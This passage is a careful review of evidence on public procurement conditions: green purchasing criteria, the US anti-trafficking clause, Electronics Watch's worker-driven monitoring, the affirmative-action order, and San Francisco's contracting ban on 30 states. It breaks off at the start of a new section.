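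Most kinds of green criteria had little effect on bidding by either large or small firms. Requiring an environmental management system made firms less likely to bid and reduced the number of bids per contract. Asking for eco-labelled products made firms more likely to bid, probably because firms that already used such products saw an advantage. Neither response by itself makes suppliers greener, because the firms that were attracted already met the criteria and those that stayed away did not change their practices.

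However, the Swedish data show which firms bid but not which products the winners used, so a steady number of bidders does not prove that no firm adapted. A firm that expects to earn €20,000 from a contract would spend €5,000 on greener products and still bid.

Mandatory criteria can also exclude firms that do bid. More than half of the Swedish firms had a bid disqualified at least once for missing some mandatory criterion, environmental or not. Bidders were less likely to qualify when the buyer asked for a management system. They could describe their own system instead of showing a certificate, and officials may have found the descriptions hard to judge. Buyers said in only one tender in ten that they would monitor the environmental promises, so a firm could also make promises in its bid without changing its practices.

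Green criteria reduce competition in some markets. According to Krieger and Zipperer, Vigren found that they lowered the number of firms bidding for bus contracts. A bus operator may have to replace vehicles to meet a criterion, while a cleaning firm can switch detergents within a week. But in a study of 41 purchases by Norwegian authorities, Igarashi and colleagues found that environmental criteria had little influence on the choice of supplier.

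### What the winners did next

Krieger and Zipperer looked for changes inside German firms. A national survey asked firms in 2009 and 2015 whether, in the previous three years, they had introduced products that used less energy, polluted less or were easier to recycle. It also asked about cleaner production processes. The two economists matched the answers to the EU's procurement database and read the award criteria of every contract the firms had won. They counted a contract as green if its criteria mentioned matters such as emissions, recycling or simply "environment".

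The study compared firms that had won a green contract in the previous three years with all other firms, adjusting for size, industry and research spending. It also adjusted for whether a firm won a green contract at any time from 2006 to 2015, which helps separate the effect of winning from the traits of firms that tend to win.

| Outcome | Share of firms reporting it | Effect of a green win, in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
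|---|---|---|---|
| Greener products, all firms | 35% | +20 | +2 to +38 |
| Greener processes, all firms | 54% | +10 | −10 to +30 |
| Greener products, under 250 staff | 33% | +25 | +1 to +49 |
| Greener products, larger firms | 51% | +11 | −22 to +44 |

ZEW's *Green Public Procurement Criteria Encourage Green Product Innovation*, a summary from the institute where Krieger works, concludes that green procurement encourages innovation especially among small and medium-sized firms. This is plausible, since one contract matters more to a small firm, but the estimated ranges for small and large firms overlap so much that the effect could be the same in both. The data also don't rule out an effect on process innovation as large as the one on product innovation.

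The ranges are wide because only about 36 of the 7,224 observations (0.5%) involved a recent green contract win. With the 2008 data alone, the estimated effect on products is almost twice as large, at 39 points.

The order of events is also uncertain. The contract win and the new product both fall within the same three years, so a firm may have launched the product first and won the contract because of it. Krieger and Zipperer found that firms that would win green contracts after 2008 were no more likely than others to have introduced greener products by then. They also found that small firms that won a green contract in 2009–2011 were 37 percentage points more likely to introduce a greener product in 2012–2014. Both results suggest that winning came first, though the second is again based on few winners.

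To count as an innovation in the survey, a product only has to be new to the firm, so a printer that starts offering recycled paper counts as much as one that invents a cleaner ink. The firms also judged for themselves whether their innovations had benefited the environment.

Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida (2024), in *The Greener, the Better?*, measured company emissions to study an American programme that requires federal agencies to buy certain products, from paper to park benches, with the highest recycled content practicable. The programme covers about $88 billion of purchases a year. Of the 1,023 publicly traded companies they followed from 2007 to 2019, 356 won at least one contract under the programme.

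These companies won their first green contract in different years, so the effect of winning can be estimated with a method called staggered difference-in-differences. If the companies that first won in 2012 had cut their emissions per dollar of assets by 12% by 2015, and companies that never won had cut theirs by 7%, the estimated effect of winning would be a cut of 5 percentage points. The method repeats this comparison for every starting year and averages the results. It works if the two groups' emissions per dollar of assets would have moved alike without the contracts, and they did move alike before the first contract.

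The estimated fall is about 5%, which appeared after roughly two years and then grew. It is statistically significant only after adjusting for differences between sectors. Most of the fall came from the companies' own fuel use and production rather than the electricity they bought. The companies also spent more on research, which may explain how they achieved the reduction.

Total emissions did not clearly fall. The central estimate is a 21% reduction, but the margin of error easily includes no change. This estimate is also hard to reconcile with the estimated 5% fall in emissions per dollar of assets. If total emissions fell by 21% and the winners' assets grew, as they seem to have done, emissions per dollar of assets should have fallen by more than 21%. This inconsistency is a reason not to rely on the exact size of either estimate.

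Green contracts were also a tiny share of the winners' revenue, averaging $12.9 million a year out of $30.9 billion, or about 0.04%. It is surprising that such small contracts would cut a whole company's emission intensity by 5%. A company might change its production to win larger contracts later, or because the new production line serves all its customers. But it might also have entered the federal market as part of a wider modernisation that would have cut emissions anyway.

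Emission intensity fell by 13% at companies with above-median green sales and by 4.6% at the rest, which is some evidence that the contracts caused the reductions. *The Greener, the Better?* (Chiappinelli, Dalò and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports the same main findings.

Titl, who joined as an author of that version, also worked on the 2026 study of the CO2 Performance Ladder, the Dutch scheme that gives certified firms an advantage in tenders. In that study, Ryu and colleagues used the same method to test whether a firm's first win in a Ladder tender improved its patents. SKAO, the foundation that manages the Ladder, published the study on the scheme's website and has an interest in a favourable result, so the choices behind the result deserve a close look.

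The main outcome is a score from 0 to 100 for the technical quality of a firm's patents compared with others in its field. Most firms score between 68 and 72. Winning a Ladder contract raised the score by an average of 0.28 points for firms that already had a certificate or obtained one within two years. Ryu and colleagues consider this meaningful because a firm's score normally moves by less than 0.1 points a year.

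They chose this score partly for theoretical reasons and partly because it was the only measure that showed a clear link to the Ladder. The number of patents, their overall quality and their market appeal did not change. Choosing an outcome after seeing the results makes a false positive more likely. If four unrelated measures each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

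The study attributes the effect to the certificate because winners without one showed no clear gain. But on another of its averages, certified winners gained 0.43 points and uncertified winners 0.42, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The effect was larger for big contracts and in research-intensive industries. This is plausible, but a study that divides its sample in many ways will usually find a large effect in some group.

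Patents are a strange measure for a scheme used mostly in construction, because a contractor that replaces its diesel excavators with electric ones makes the kind of change the Ladder is meant to encourage but has nothing to patent. An older study by Rietbergen and Blok linked the Ladder to emissions in the Netherlands, but Chiappinelli and colleagues class it with work that estimates potential rather than actual effects.

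### Whether private buyers followed

Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, tested whether environmental rules for public buildings changed private ones. Between 2001 and 2008, some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), which awards points for features such as efficient heating. The rules did not apply to private developers.

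Cities that adopt such rules tend to be richer and greener, so their developers might have built green anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched 26 of them with 180 other cities that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among their cars, a rough gauge of green tastes. For each year a rule was in place, developers in the city registered 2.1 more private buildings for LEED than developers in the matched cities. This is an increase of about 30%, since the matched sample averaged 7.4 registrations per city over the whole period.

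City officials might also have quietly favoured green projects when they issued building permits. The study therefore looked at neighbouring cities that had no rule of their own, where those officials had no power over permits. Private registrations in the neighbouring cities were 12% higher than in their own matched group.

The evidence is weaker when each city is compared with its own past. The increase in private registrations is then no longer statistically clear in the 26 cities with a rule, though it is still clear in the 80 neighbouring cities. The number of building professionals who passed the LEED exam also rose faster in the neighbouring cities, but the faster rise there began before the rules took effect. News of a planned rule or growing interest in green building across the region might explain the early start.

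Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock between developers and architects. Few architects knew the LEED standard, so developers hesitated to plan LEED buildings, which left architects little reason to learn it. When a city promised to build to the standard, architects had a reason to take the LEED exam, and private developers could then hire them. Publicity is a less likely explanation, because the rules had no greater effect in cities whose residents had greener tastes.

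Registering a building only declares an intention to certify it. Engineering studies suggest that LEED buildings use less energy, but LEED gives more weight to a building's design than to its measured consumption, and a developer can earn points by installing bicycle racks. The Californian results therefore show that LEED spread, but not that pollution fell.

### When public demand displaces private buyers

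Green purchasing could also have the opposite effect on private buyers. If a government buys more of a green product and suppliers cannot easily make more, the price rises and some private buyers switch to a dirtier product. Marron set out this objection in 1997. Simcoe and Toffel discuss it, as do Chiappinelli and colleagues.

Suppose that private customers buy 100,000 boxes of recycled paper a year at €10 a box, which is all the mills produce. Each €1 increase in the price reduces private demand by 10,000 boxes. A government then replaces 20,000 boxes of ordinary paper with recycled. Making a box of recycled paper emits 0.5 kg of carbon dioxide, compared with 1 kg for ordinary paper, so the government's own switch saves 10 tonnes.

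The total effect depends on how much more the mills produce when the price rises, and on what the displaced customers buy instead, which might be ordinary paper or cheap imported paper that emits 1.5 kg a box.

| Extra boxes the mills make per €1 rise | Price increase | Private boxes displaced | Extra recycled boxes made | Change in emissions if displaced buyers choose ordinary paper | If they choose imported paper |
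|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | €0.50 | 5,000 | 15,000 | −7.5 tonnes | −5 tonnes |
| 10,000 | €1.00 | 10,000 | 10,000 | −5 tonnes | No change |
| None | €2.00 | 20,000 | None | No change | +10 tonnes |

In the last row, the mills are already at full capacity, so the government's 20,000 boxes would otherwise have gone to private customers. The government can report that all its paper is recycled, but the mills make no more recycled paper than before. Emissions rise if the displaced customers choose something dirtier than the paper the government gave up. The increase would be smaller if some of them used less paper, and could be larger if ordinary paper became cheaper because the government stopped buying it and more customers bought it as a result.

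Public orders don't displace private purchases if the mills can expand at the same cost. If large public orders let the mills produce more cheaply, private purchases increase. For example, if the price fell by €0.50 instead of rising, private customers would buy 5,000 more boxes. Public demand also drew in private buyers in the deadlock over LEED, because it led more architects to learn the standard.

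Simcoe and Toffel found no clear example of displacement in green procurement, though they cite evidence that the supply of green electricity responded little to subsidies. In farming, however, Lindström and colleagues found that public purchases of organic food in Sweden increased the amount of organic farmland, as Krieger and Zipperer report.

Chiappinelli and colleagues argue that green contracts did not displace private sales, because the winners' private revenue rose. But that revenue was already growing faster than other companies' before the first contract. Their measure also combines green and other private sales. If a mill diverted its recycled paper to the government and sold its old customers ordinary paper instead, as Marron feared, its private revenue would not fall.

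Suppliers gain nothing by exceeding a minimum standard, so a mill that might have offered paper with 60% recycled content may offer only 30% if that is the minimum. The American programme tries to avoid this by publishing the range of recycled content available on the market and telling agencies to buy as close to the top of that range as practicable.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because some of the outcomes they measured are harder to achieve than others. The German study, which found a large effect, measured only whether a firm had introduced a greener product. A firm can easily do that by offering one product that is a little greener. Cutting a whole company's emissions is much harder, so it is not surprising that the American estimate is only 5%.

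The buyer's importance to the supplier seems to matter too. The American effect was largest at companies with the most green sales, and the Dutch effect was largest on large contracts. In the United States, public bodies account for about a quarter of spending on building maintenance and repair, so architects there have good reason to learn a standard that public bodies favour. Simcoe and Toffel warn against expecting similar results where the government buys little or where a standard is already well established. Swedish cleaning firms that disliked a public tender could find work in private offices instead.

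None of the studies of winners fully solves the selection problem. A stronger test would compare firms that narrowly won a green tender with firms that narrowly lost the same one, since chance largely decides which of them wins. That comparison wasn't possible for the Ladder because the Dutch records name only the winners. The Swedish records include every bid but not what the firms did afterwards.

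The German study found no clear effect on production processes, while the American study found lower emissions from the companies' own operations. These findings may be compatible. A requirement for recycled content applies to the product, but a mill can meet it only by changing how it works. Also, more than half of the German firms had already reported at least one greener process, and if one of them won a contract and improved a second process, the survey recorded no difference.

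## Human-rights and equal-employment clauses and what they changed

Researchers could judge green contracts from records of emissions and building registrations. There are fewer records of forced labour, because employers hide it and workers who owe money are often afraid to report it. The racial make-up of a workforce is much easier to measure, and large American employers have had to report theirs to the federal government for decades. Economists therefore know more about what an equal-employment condition achieved than about what any forced-labour clause did.

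### The American anti-trafficking clause

Since 2007, every US federal contract has had to include a clause against human trafficking. The current text, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Combating Trafficking in Persons* (2025), forbids contractors to use forced labour in performing the contract. It also bans practices that make it hard for workers to leave, such as taking away their passports, misleading them about pay or living conditions, or housing them below local safety standards. Employers must often pay for a foreign worker's journey home.

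The ban on recruitment fees may matter most. Migrants who borrow money to pay a recruiter cannot easily leave a bad job until they repay the loan, which is known as debt bondage. The clause counts charges for visas, medical examinations and travel as fees, along with kickbacks. It applies whether the employer, a broker or a subcontractor collects the money, so an employer can't avoid the ban by using a middleman.

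Most of the clause is a product condition, since it protects employees who work directly on the contract. The ban on severe forms of trafficking is wider, because it binds the contractor for as long as the contract runs, even if the victims work on something else.

Contractors need a written compliance plan if they supply more than $700,000 of goods or services from abroad. The plan must include:

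- training for employees and a way for them to report abuse without retaliation
- a recruitment and wage plan that rules out fees
- a housing plan, if the contractor provides housing
- procedures for detecting trafficking by subcontractors at every level and dropping those responsible.

The contractor must post the relevant parts at the workplace and on its website, but it gives the plan to the government only on request. A companion provision, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Certification Regarding Trafficking in Persons Compliance Plan* (2025), requires the expected winner to submit a certificate before the award. The contractor must then certify every year that it has a plan and that, after due diligence, it knows of no abuses or has dealt with those it found. This is stronger than the affidavit Los Angeles asks of its clothing suppliers because the contractor must check for abuses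 before it signs.

Suppliers do not need the plan or the certificates for ordinary commercial goods they sell to the government unmodified. An agency could spend $5 million on standard office printers made in Asia without asking for either. The supplier would still have to obey the bans and put the clause in its subcontracts.

Enforcement relies heavily on contractors reporting themselves. They must immediately tell the contracting officer (the official in charge of the contract) and the agency's inspector general about any credible allegation. The government can then suspend payments, order the contractor to drop a subcontractor, end the contract or begin debarment, but there is no fixed penalty like San Francisco's 20% charge. Under the instructions to officials, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, the officer must record a proven violation in a federal database and "consider"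 the remedies.

### What happened when auditors checked

*Human Trafficking* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how four agencies applied these rules. GAO chose 12 contracts from the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and the foreign-aid agency USAID, all involving work abroad and large enough to need a compliance plan. It also summarised a 2023 review by USAID's inspector general of 27 contracts and grants in Asia.

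| | GAO's 12 contracts | USAID's 27 awards in Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct clause included | 12 | 20 |
| All required certificates obtained | 4 | 9 |
| Compliance plan produced | 6 | 17 |
| Plan met every minimum requirement | 2 | 0 |

Twelve contracts are too few to estimate a rate for the whole government, but GAO had picked countries and types of work with a known risk of trafficking, where officials had the most reason to check.

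The agencies were good at inserting the clause, which USAID's software did automatically, but much worse at the steps that required someone to act. Officials asked for the contractor's plan on only one of the 12 contracts. One officer reviewed and approved a plan that lacked required parts. Another "plan" was a section of a document about gender equality and contained none of the required parts.

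Some officials at the Defense and State Departments thought a general statement in the government's supplier register could replace the certificate due before an award, but the White House budget office said it could not. Of 27 officials GAO contacted, 22 had taken the anti-trafficking course, but ten of those took it only after GAO contacted them or because of its questions. An earlier GAO review interviewed 14 Army and Navy contracting officials and found that only two knew of their oversight duties, according to the National Law Review's *Does Your Contract Work Abroad Require A Combatting Trafficking In Persons Compliance Plan?*.

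Officials did more monitoring than they documented. On seven of the 12 contracts, they had interviewed workers, observed worksites or done something similar. They knew of no trafficking on any of the 12, and for each contract at least one official called the risk low. Some pointed out that the work took place on a secure compound or military base, which is weak reassurance. Military investigators had confirmed that between 2015 and 2017 a contractor serving food on American bases in Kuwait underpaid its workers, held their passports and charged them excessive fees.

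Requests for better plans did not bring quick improvement. In 2022 the State Department's inspector general reviewed 13 plans and found that none met all the criteria tested. The department then told bidders to submit plans with their offers. For the one contract in GAO's sample that fell under the new rule, the plan arrived about seven months after the award.

The suspension and debarment offices at all four agencies said they received no referrals of investigated trafficking allegations in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The Defense Department's inspector general was investigating allegations during that time, so the absence of referrals does not mean there was no trafficking. Some contractors told GAO they had acted against subcontractors that broke their anti-trafficking policies. These self-reported actions are the most direct sign that the clause changed anything.

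Contractors can save a lot of money by cheating. Suppose a contractor brings 300 migrant workers to a building site at a cost of $1,000 each. It saves $300,000 if it lets recruiters charge the workers instead, and it has little reason to fear discovery if the official never asks for the plan or speaks to workers.

No study appears to have measured whether workers on federal contracts pay lower fees or keep their passports more often than similar workers elsewhere. The audits found that officials neglected the clause's checks, but they cannot show how many contractors obeyed it anyway.

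### European buyers pool their monitoring

Public buyers in Europe share the work of checking suppliers, as Los Angeles and San Francisco do. Sweden's regions, which run most public healthcare, use a common code of conduct for suppliers and share audits. A supplier can then answer one set of questions instead of a different set for each region.

Electronics Watch takes pooling further. Public bodies that join pay dues and use its model contract terms. In return, it monitors factories through nearby labour organisations. It calls this "worker-driven monitoring", because workers can bring problems to someone they know at any time instead of waiting for an auditor to visit. One member, Advanced Procurement for Universities and Colleges, buys computers and other equipment for Scotland's 60 universities and colleges. Electronics Watch also lists a project with the Swedish regions.

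Its best-known case concerns Cal-Comp, a Thai manufacturer of printers and external hard drives that employs many migrants from Myanmar. The workers had paid recruiters the equivalent of 30 to 90 days' wages to get their jobs, according to Electronics Watch's *Cal-Comp* (2020). In 2016, Thai law had barred agencies in Thailand from charging migrants for recruitment, so the agencies instead charged agents in Myanmar 6,000 to 12,000 baht (€158 to €316) for each worker they sent, and those agents recovered the money from the workers.

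Ordinary audits were likely to miss the full recruitment fees, because recruiters told workers that if they revealed them, customers would cancel their orders and the workers would lose overtime or their jobs. The threat was believable, since some customers do respond to abuses by leaving, as Workwear Outfitters did at the MBI factory in Haiti. A condition that a buyer enforces mainly by withdrawing orders can therefore give workers a reason to hide violations.

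The Migrant Worker Rights Network, a membership organisation of workers from Myanmar, learned about the fees from workers who contacted it. The network and Electronics Watch interviewed more than 60 workers and 11 recruitment agents, and collected documents to check their accounts. The case then took three years.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2015 | HP, one of Cal-Comp's main customers, finds that workers are paying fees |
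| November 2016 | Electronics Watch makes its first report |
| 2017 | Workers get their passports back |
| February 2019 | Electronics Watch publishes its findings |
| November 2019 | Cal-Comp agrees to repay current migrant workers, and former ones hired since the start of 2016 |
| February 2020 | More than 1,000 workers in a separate division have still received nothing |

Cal-Comp repaid part of the fees before the final settlement, but early remedies did not end the problem. Electronics Watch's *Compensating Migrant Workers in Thailand and Reducing Risk of Debt Bondage* describes a Thai factory, probably Cal-Comp, that returned passports and began paying compensation. Workers then made new reports in April and May 2017.

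Under a €5 million settlement, 10,570 workers received compensation, according to Electronics Watch's *IT workers no longer paying to get a job*. That is about €470 each, or 55 shifts' pay at €8 or €9 a shift. An outside auditor hired by Cal-Comp verified the workers' claims about the fees. Electronics Watch has an interest in showing success, but it also disclosed that Cal-Comp had left some workers out.

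It is less clear how much credit public buyers deserve. HP had banned such fees in June 2015 and found them at Cal-Comp more than a year before the first outside report. The Responsible Business Alliance, the electronics industry's association for labour and environmental standards, attributed the result to companies acting together. Electronics Watch agrees that pressure from many customers was indispensable. It reports that public buyers expressed concern to their suppliers, but does not mention any buyer ending a contract or claiming damages.

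Still, HP's discovery was not enough on its own, and the workers went more than four years without being repaid in full. The monitor probably helped most by establishing how much each worker had paid and by continuing to report after the first partial remedies. Public buyers helped fund that work through their dues.

The settlement also seems to have prompted repayments at other companies. Workers at a company that supplies Cal-Comp heard about it and contacted the Migrant Worker Rights Network, and Electronics Watch filed a complaint in late 2020. Within seven months the company had repaid workers more than they had been charged. By the summer of 2021 a second supplier had announced repayments without any formal complaint. These are unusually direct examples of spillover, because the workers at the first supplier were responding to the Cal-Comp payments.

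Organisations other than the monitor confirmed the abuse in a later case. Electronics Watch told the Responsible Business Alliance in October 2022 that a migrant worker had been abducted and forcibly sent home. By February 2023 he had received about €4,000, equal to the wages due under his contract, and a refund of his recruitment fees. An audit by the alliance that month confirmed that other workers had paid fees too, and in August an independent investigation calculated how much they were owed.

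Factories fix some kinds of violation more readily than others. At the Tripod factory in Wuxi, China, monitoring in 2024 uncovered sexual harassment of a student worker, wage deductions, unfair recruitment and excessive hours. The managers accepted the findings and reported corrective steps, according to Electronics Watch, but by April 2026 the factory had not dealt with the excessive hours. Cutting hours means hiring more people or producing less, so the cost continues for as long as the factory complies.

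Such cases show that pooled monitoring can get money back to particular workers, but not how often it succeeds, because organisations are more likely to publish a case study when they have a result to report.

### The equal-employment order

President Kennedy first told government contractors to "take affirmative action" against discrimination in 1961. President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 replaced that rule in 1965, and the government extended it to cover sex discrimination two years later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

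Its main requirements covered firms with at least 50 employees and a federal contract worth $50,000 or more. These firms had to write an affirmative action plan for each workplace and update it every year. The plan compared the number of women and minority employees in each type of job with the number of qualified people available locally. If a firm fell short, it had to set goals and a timetable and make a "good faith" effort to meet them.

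The condition applied to the whole company. If one of its factories made boots for the army, its shops and offices needed affirmative action plans too. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) cites a Labor Department estimate that covered firms employed about a quarter of American workers.

A specialised agency, the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, enforced the order. In 2004 it carried out 6,529 reviews, covering about 1% of the workplaces under the order. It first examined the plan and personnel records, then visited the workplace if it suspected a violation. Serious violations usually led to a negotiated agreement, sometimes with back pay. In 2004 such settlements brought $34.5 million to more than 9,000 workers, an average of at most about $3,800 per worker.

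The agency was unlikely to review any one workplace. If it chose at random, a workplace covered for six years had about a 6% chance of at least one review. But a firm with 20 workplaces had about an 18% chance of at least one review in a single year.

The government debarred only 43 companies up to 2001, out of more than 500,000 that had been contractors since 1972, and it later reinstated most of them. Many firms also seem to have written their plans only when asked. In 2015, close to 85% of the workplaces selected for review failed to submit theirs within 30 days, according to ASE's *GAO Issues Report on OFCCP Activities*.

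### Miller's evidence that the change lasted

Miller used the reports that large private firms file with the government each year on the race and sex of their employees. Firms without federal contracts file them too, which makes a comparison possible. His main sample was 36,030 workplaces that, between 1978 and 2004, became subject to the order and later stopped being contractors. He compared these with about 160,000 workplaces that never had a contract.

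The method is an event study, which lines up workplaces by the year of their first contract. In words, the model is:

Black share of employees = the workplace's usual level + the regional trend that year + an adjustment for size + the effect of being *j* years before or after the first contract

The Black share of employees was flat before a firm's first contract and began to rise as soon as the contract started, which suggests that firms did not win contracts because they were already hiring more Black workers. After five years the share was almost 0.9 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. For a workplace of 170 people, about the average in the sample, this means one or two more Black employees. But Miller calculates that a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole American workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white people.

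More surprisingly, the Black share of employees kept rising after firms lost their contracts and no longer had to comply. It rose by another 0.8 percentage points over the next five years, though in the main sample the increase slowed from about 0.32 points a year to 0.17.

The share rose as much at firms that never won another contract as at those that did, which is evidence against one explanation Miller considered, that these firms were preparing to bid again. He thinks the order led employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as job tests, trained personnel staff and links with employment agencies. An employer with poor information about applicants may rely on stereotypes. Once it has paid for better methods, it has no reason to abandon them when the contract ends. Miller could not rule out other explanations, such as Black employees recommending people they knew.

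His main sample is unusual because about half the workplaces were in retail and all of them held contracts only temporarily. The result may not apply to a shipyard that has worked for the navy for 50 years.

### Why an earlier study found a smaller effect

*The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (Kurtulus 2015; journal version 2016) used the same kind of reports from more than 100,000 firms between 1973 and 2003. It compared each firm's workforce in years with and without a contract, allowing for trends in the firm's industry and region.

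| Group | Change in share of employees while the firm was a contractor, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Black women | +0.041 |
| Black men | +0.040 |
| Native American women | +0.008 |
| Native American men | +0.014 |
| White women | −0.122 |
| White men | +0.09 |
| Hispanic and Asian women and men | No clear change |

The combined gain for Black workers is less than a tenth of Miller's estimate, or less than one person in a firm of 1,000. The fall for white women is also hard to reconcile with the order's aims, though Miller too found little effect on women's employment.

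Miller argues that comparing contract years with other years hides an effect that lasts beyond the contract. For example, a firm whose workforce would have stayed 14% Black without a contract might change how it hires because of the order.

| Years | Contract? | Average Black share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No | 14.0% |
| 4–6 | Yes | 14.4% |
| 7–9 | No | 14.8% |

The average is 14.4% in both the contract years and the other six years, so the comparison shows no effect, even though the order has raised the share by 0.8 points. Kurtulus's results suggest that this problem is real, because firms did not reduce their shares of Black or Native American workers after their contracts ended.

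The two studies also disagree about when the order worked. Kurtulus found that contractors gained most on other firms in the 1970s and early 1980s. The Reagan administration then weakened enforcement. Between 1979 and 1985 the enforcement agency lost 10% of its staff and 20% of its budget, and one review that should have taken 60 days took five years. For Black women, contractors' lead over other firms fell sharply during the 1980s and did not recover. Miller, by contrast, found substantial effects after the Reagan years, when enforcement was stronger again.

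### The effect disappears after 2000

In *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022) matched federal contracts to employment records from 19 states for the years 2001 to 2014. They found no clear effect on the share of minority workers or on hiring.

Amano-Patiño and colleagues' results could have differed from Miller's because they used a different method, so they also repeated his analysis with the same kind of employer reports he had used. In a 2023 presentation, they reported that the effect was smaller for 1990–2004 and vanished for 2001–2014. This is strong evidence that the order itself became less effective.

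Winning a contract can change a firm's hiring for reasons unrelated to the order, such as a sudden need for more staff. The three economists therefore compared contractors just above the $50,000 threshold, who had to write a plan, with contractors just below it, who did not. They found that the plan made no detectable difference to hiring.

Weak enforcement is a more plausible explanation than that most contractors already employed enough minority workers by then, because the order also had no clear effect on firms well below the benchmark for their area, which had the most to change. The agency's staff shrank by 28% between 2001 and 2010, and a review had no measurable effect on the workplace reviewed.

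Audits may still have an effect despite that last result, because the threat of one may influence every contractor, including those never selected. A comparison of audited workplaces with the rest would miss this. Miller found larger gains at firms with several workplaces, which the agency was more likely to visit. After 2000, however, contractors as a whole showed no gain, so by then the threat seems to have had little effect either.

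The May 2025 version of *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* reports a gap between complying with the law as written and changing the workforce. A company could write its plan, record its applicants and go on hiring the same kinds of people. For the anti-trafficking clause, GAO found that even the documents were often missing.

### Records, audits and lasting change

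The employment order has the best causal evidence of the three schemes, mainly because contractors and other large firms reported the same facts every year for decades, which let economists measure the order's effects. Firms had to report whether or not they were audited, and the agency reviewed only about 1% of workplaces a year. No similar data exist for recruitment fees. Employers' own reports of these fees would be unreliable, so to measure a clause's effects the government would have to survey migrant workers on its contracts and on similar private projects.

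The evidence on the order is better, but that does not make it the most effective scheme. Its measured gains were modest, and the latest study finds none. Cal-Comp's workers, by contrast, got back nearly two months' wages on average, a benefit large enough to be clear without an event study. Still, a small average change across a quarter of the workforce may help more people in total.

Improvements are probably more likely to last if they cost little to keep. A firm that has built a better hiring system has already paid for most of it, so it may keep the system after its contract ends. But an employer that covers recruitment fees for its workers must pay again for each new recruit, and would save money by letting the fees fall on workers again. Continued monitoring is therefore more important for recruitment fees than for hiring methods.

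## What conditions cost the buyer and why some are repealed

A condition can cost the buyer money because some firms decide not to bid, which may raise the price, and because officials spend time checking forms and granting exceptions. In the early 2020s San Francisco began to examine what its conditions cost, and it has since repealed or weakened many of them.

### A boycott of 30 states

In 2016 San Francisco added Chapter 12X to its city code. It barred the city from contracting with companies headquartered in states that had recently weakened legal protections for LGBT people, and from paying for work done in those states. The city later added states with restrictive abortion or voting laws. By 2022 the list had 30 states, nine of them there only because of their abortion or voting laws.

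Most conditions require a supplier to do something, such as pay its workers more, but Chapter 12X required something most suppliers could not do. A software company in Texas could treat its gay employees well and still be ineligible unless it moved its headquarters or Texas changed its laws. ABC7 News' *SF re-examines its procurement process after business ban on 30 states backfires* describes a local LGBTQ vendor that became ineligible because a company in a banned state had bought it. The city's parks department had to get a waiver to keep using the vendor's services.

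Department heads approved 538 waivers for their own departments between July 2021 and July 2022, according to the San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst's *Impact of the Chapter 12X Contracting Ban* (2022). Of these, 80 were for contracts that predated the ban, and the other 458 covered purchases worth $254 million. The most common reason was that the ban would harm services or the city's finances, but the ordinance did not define such harm.

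Before 2021 the city kept no central record of waivers and often did not record where a supplier had its headquarters. The analyst found contracts and purchase orders worth $4.1 billion with companies in banned states between 2017 and 2022, though this total wrongly includes $151 million from Massachusetts, which the ban did not cover. Waivers limited both the ban's cost to the city and its pressure on the banned states, because if the city waives the ban for the cheapest bidder, it pays nothing extra and the bidder's home state loses nothing.

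### Where the 20% figure came from

Supporters of repeal often cited the analyst's finding that the loss of competition raised San Francisco's costs by as much as 20%. The analyst lacked the full bidding records needed to calculate this from the city's own prices, so it took the figure from a 2014 Naval Postgraduate School study of just over 50 US Defense Department contract actions, which found that full and open competition saved 20% on average.

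The analyst then looked at 31 contracts the city had awarded in 2016, before the ban took effect, to companies in states it later banned. The analyst judged that 13 of them, worth $234.6 million, had probably gone to the lowest bidder. Applying a 10% to 20% increase to those 13 contracts gave an estimated added cost of $23.5 million to $46.9 million.

This estimate assumes that all 13 winners would have been barred and that the next bidder would have charged 10% to 20% more. But the city could have granted waivers. The borrowed 10% to 20% figure is also for the benefit of full competition, while the ban removed only some competitors. The estimate depends heavily on a $138 million contract with an Indiana company, which accounts for 59% of the estimated cost. That contract must be among the 13, because the other 30 add up to less than $234.6 million.

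The analyst also made an arithmetic error in the other direction, which made the upper estimate too low. If competition cuts a price from $100 to $80, a 20% reduction, losing it raises the price from $80 to $100, a 25% increase. The upper estimate should therefore have been $58.7 million, if the defence study applied at all.

Officials stated the figure with more certainty as they repeated it. The analyst's summary turned the defence study's average into savings of "up to 20 percent". A press release from the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2023) then said that a second review, by the City Administrator, had found that costs rose by "upwards of 20% annually".

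The analyst's estimate of staff costs was much smaller, at $474,283 since the 2016–17 fiscal year. This is probably too low, since it allows departments only half an hour per waiver and counts only the 538 waivers from the final year. Officials also reported that some firms that used to win contracts had stopped bidding. The ban therefore probably raised some prices, but nobody knows by how much.

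### No sign that other states responded

The stronger argument for repeal was the ban's lack of apparent benefit. The City Administrator found that no state had cited San Francisco's bans as a reason for changing its laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote Chapter 12X, said he had expected a coalition of cities and states to form, but it never did. The analyst found no other government with a similar ban on contracts.

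A much broader boycott does seem to have worked against North Carolina, which passed a law in 2016 restricting transgender people's use of public bathrooms. Six states and several cities banned official travel there, companies halted expansion plans, and organisers cancelled concerts and sporting events. The Associated Press estimated that the state would lose at least $3.76 billion over 12 years. North Carolina repealed the bathroom rule in March 2017. San Francisco's contract ban had taken effect only the month before, so it can have contributed little.

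San Francisco exempted public works from Chapter 12X in March 2023. In April the supervisors voted 7 to 4 to repeal the whole rule, with Wiener's support.

### One condition and many

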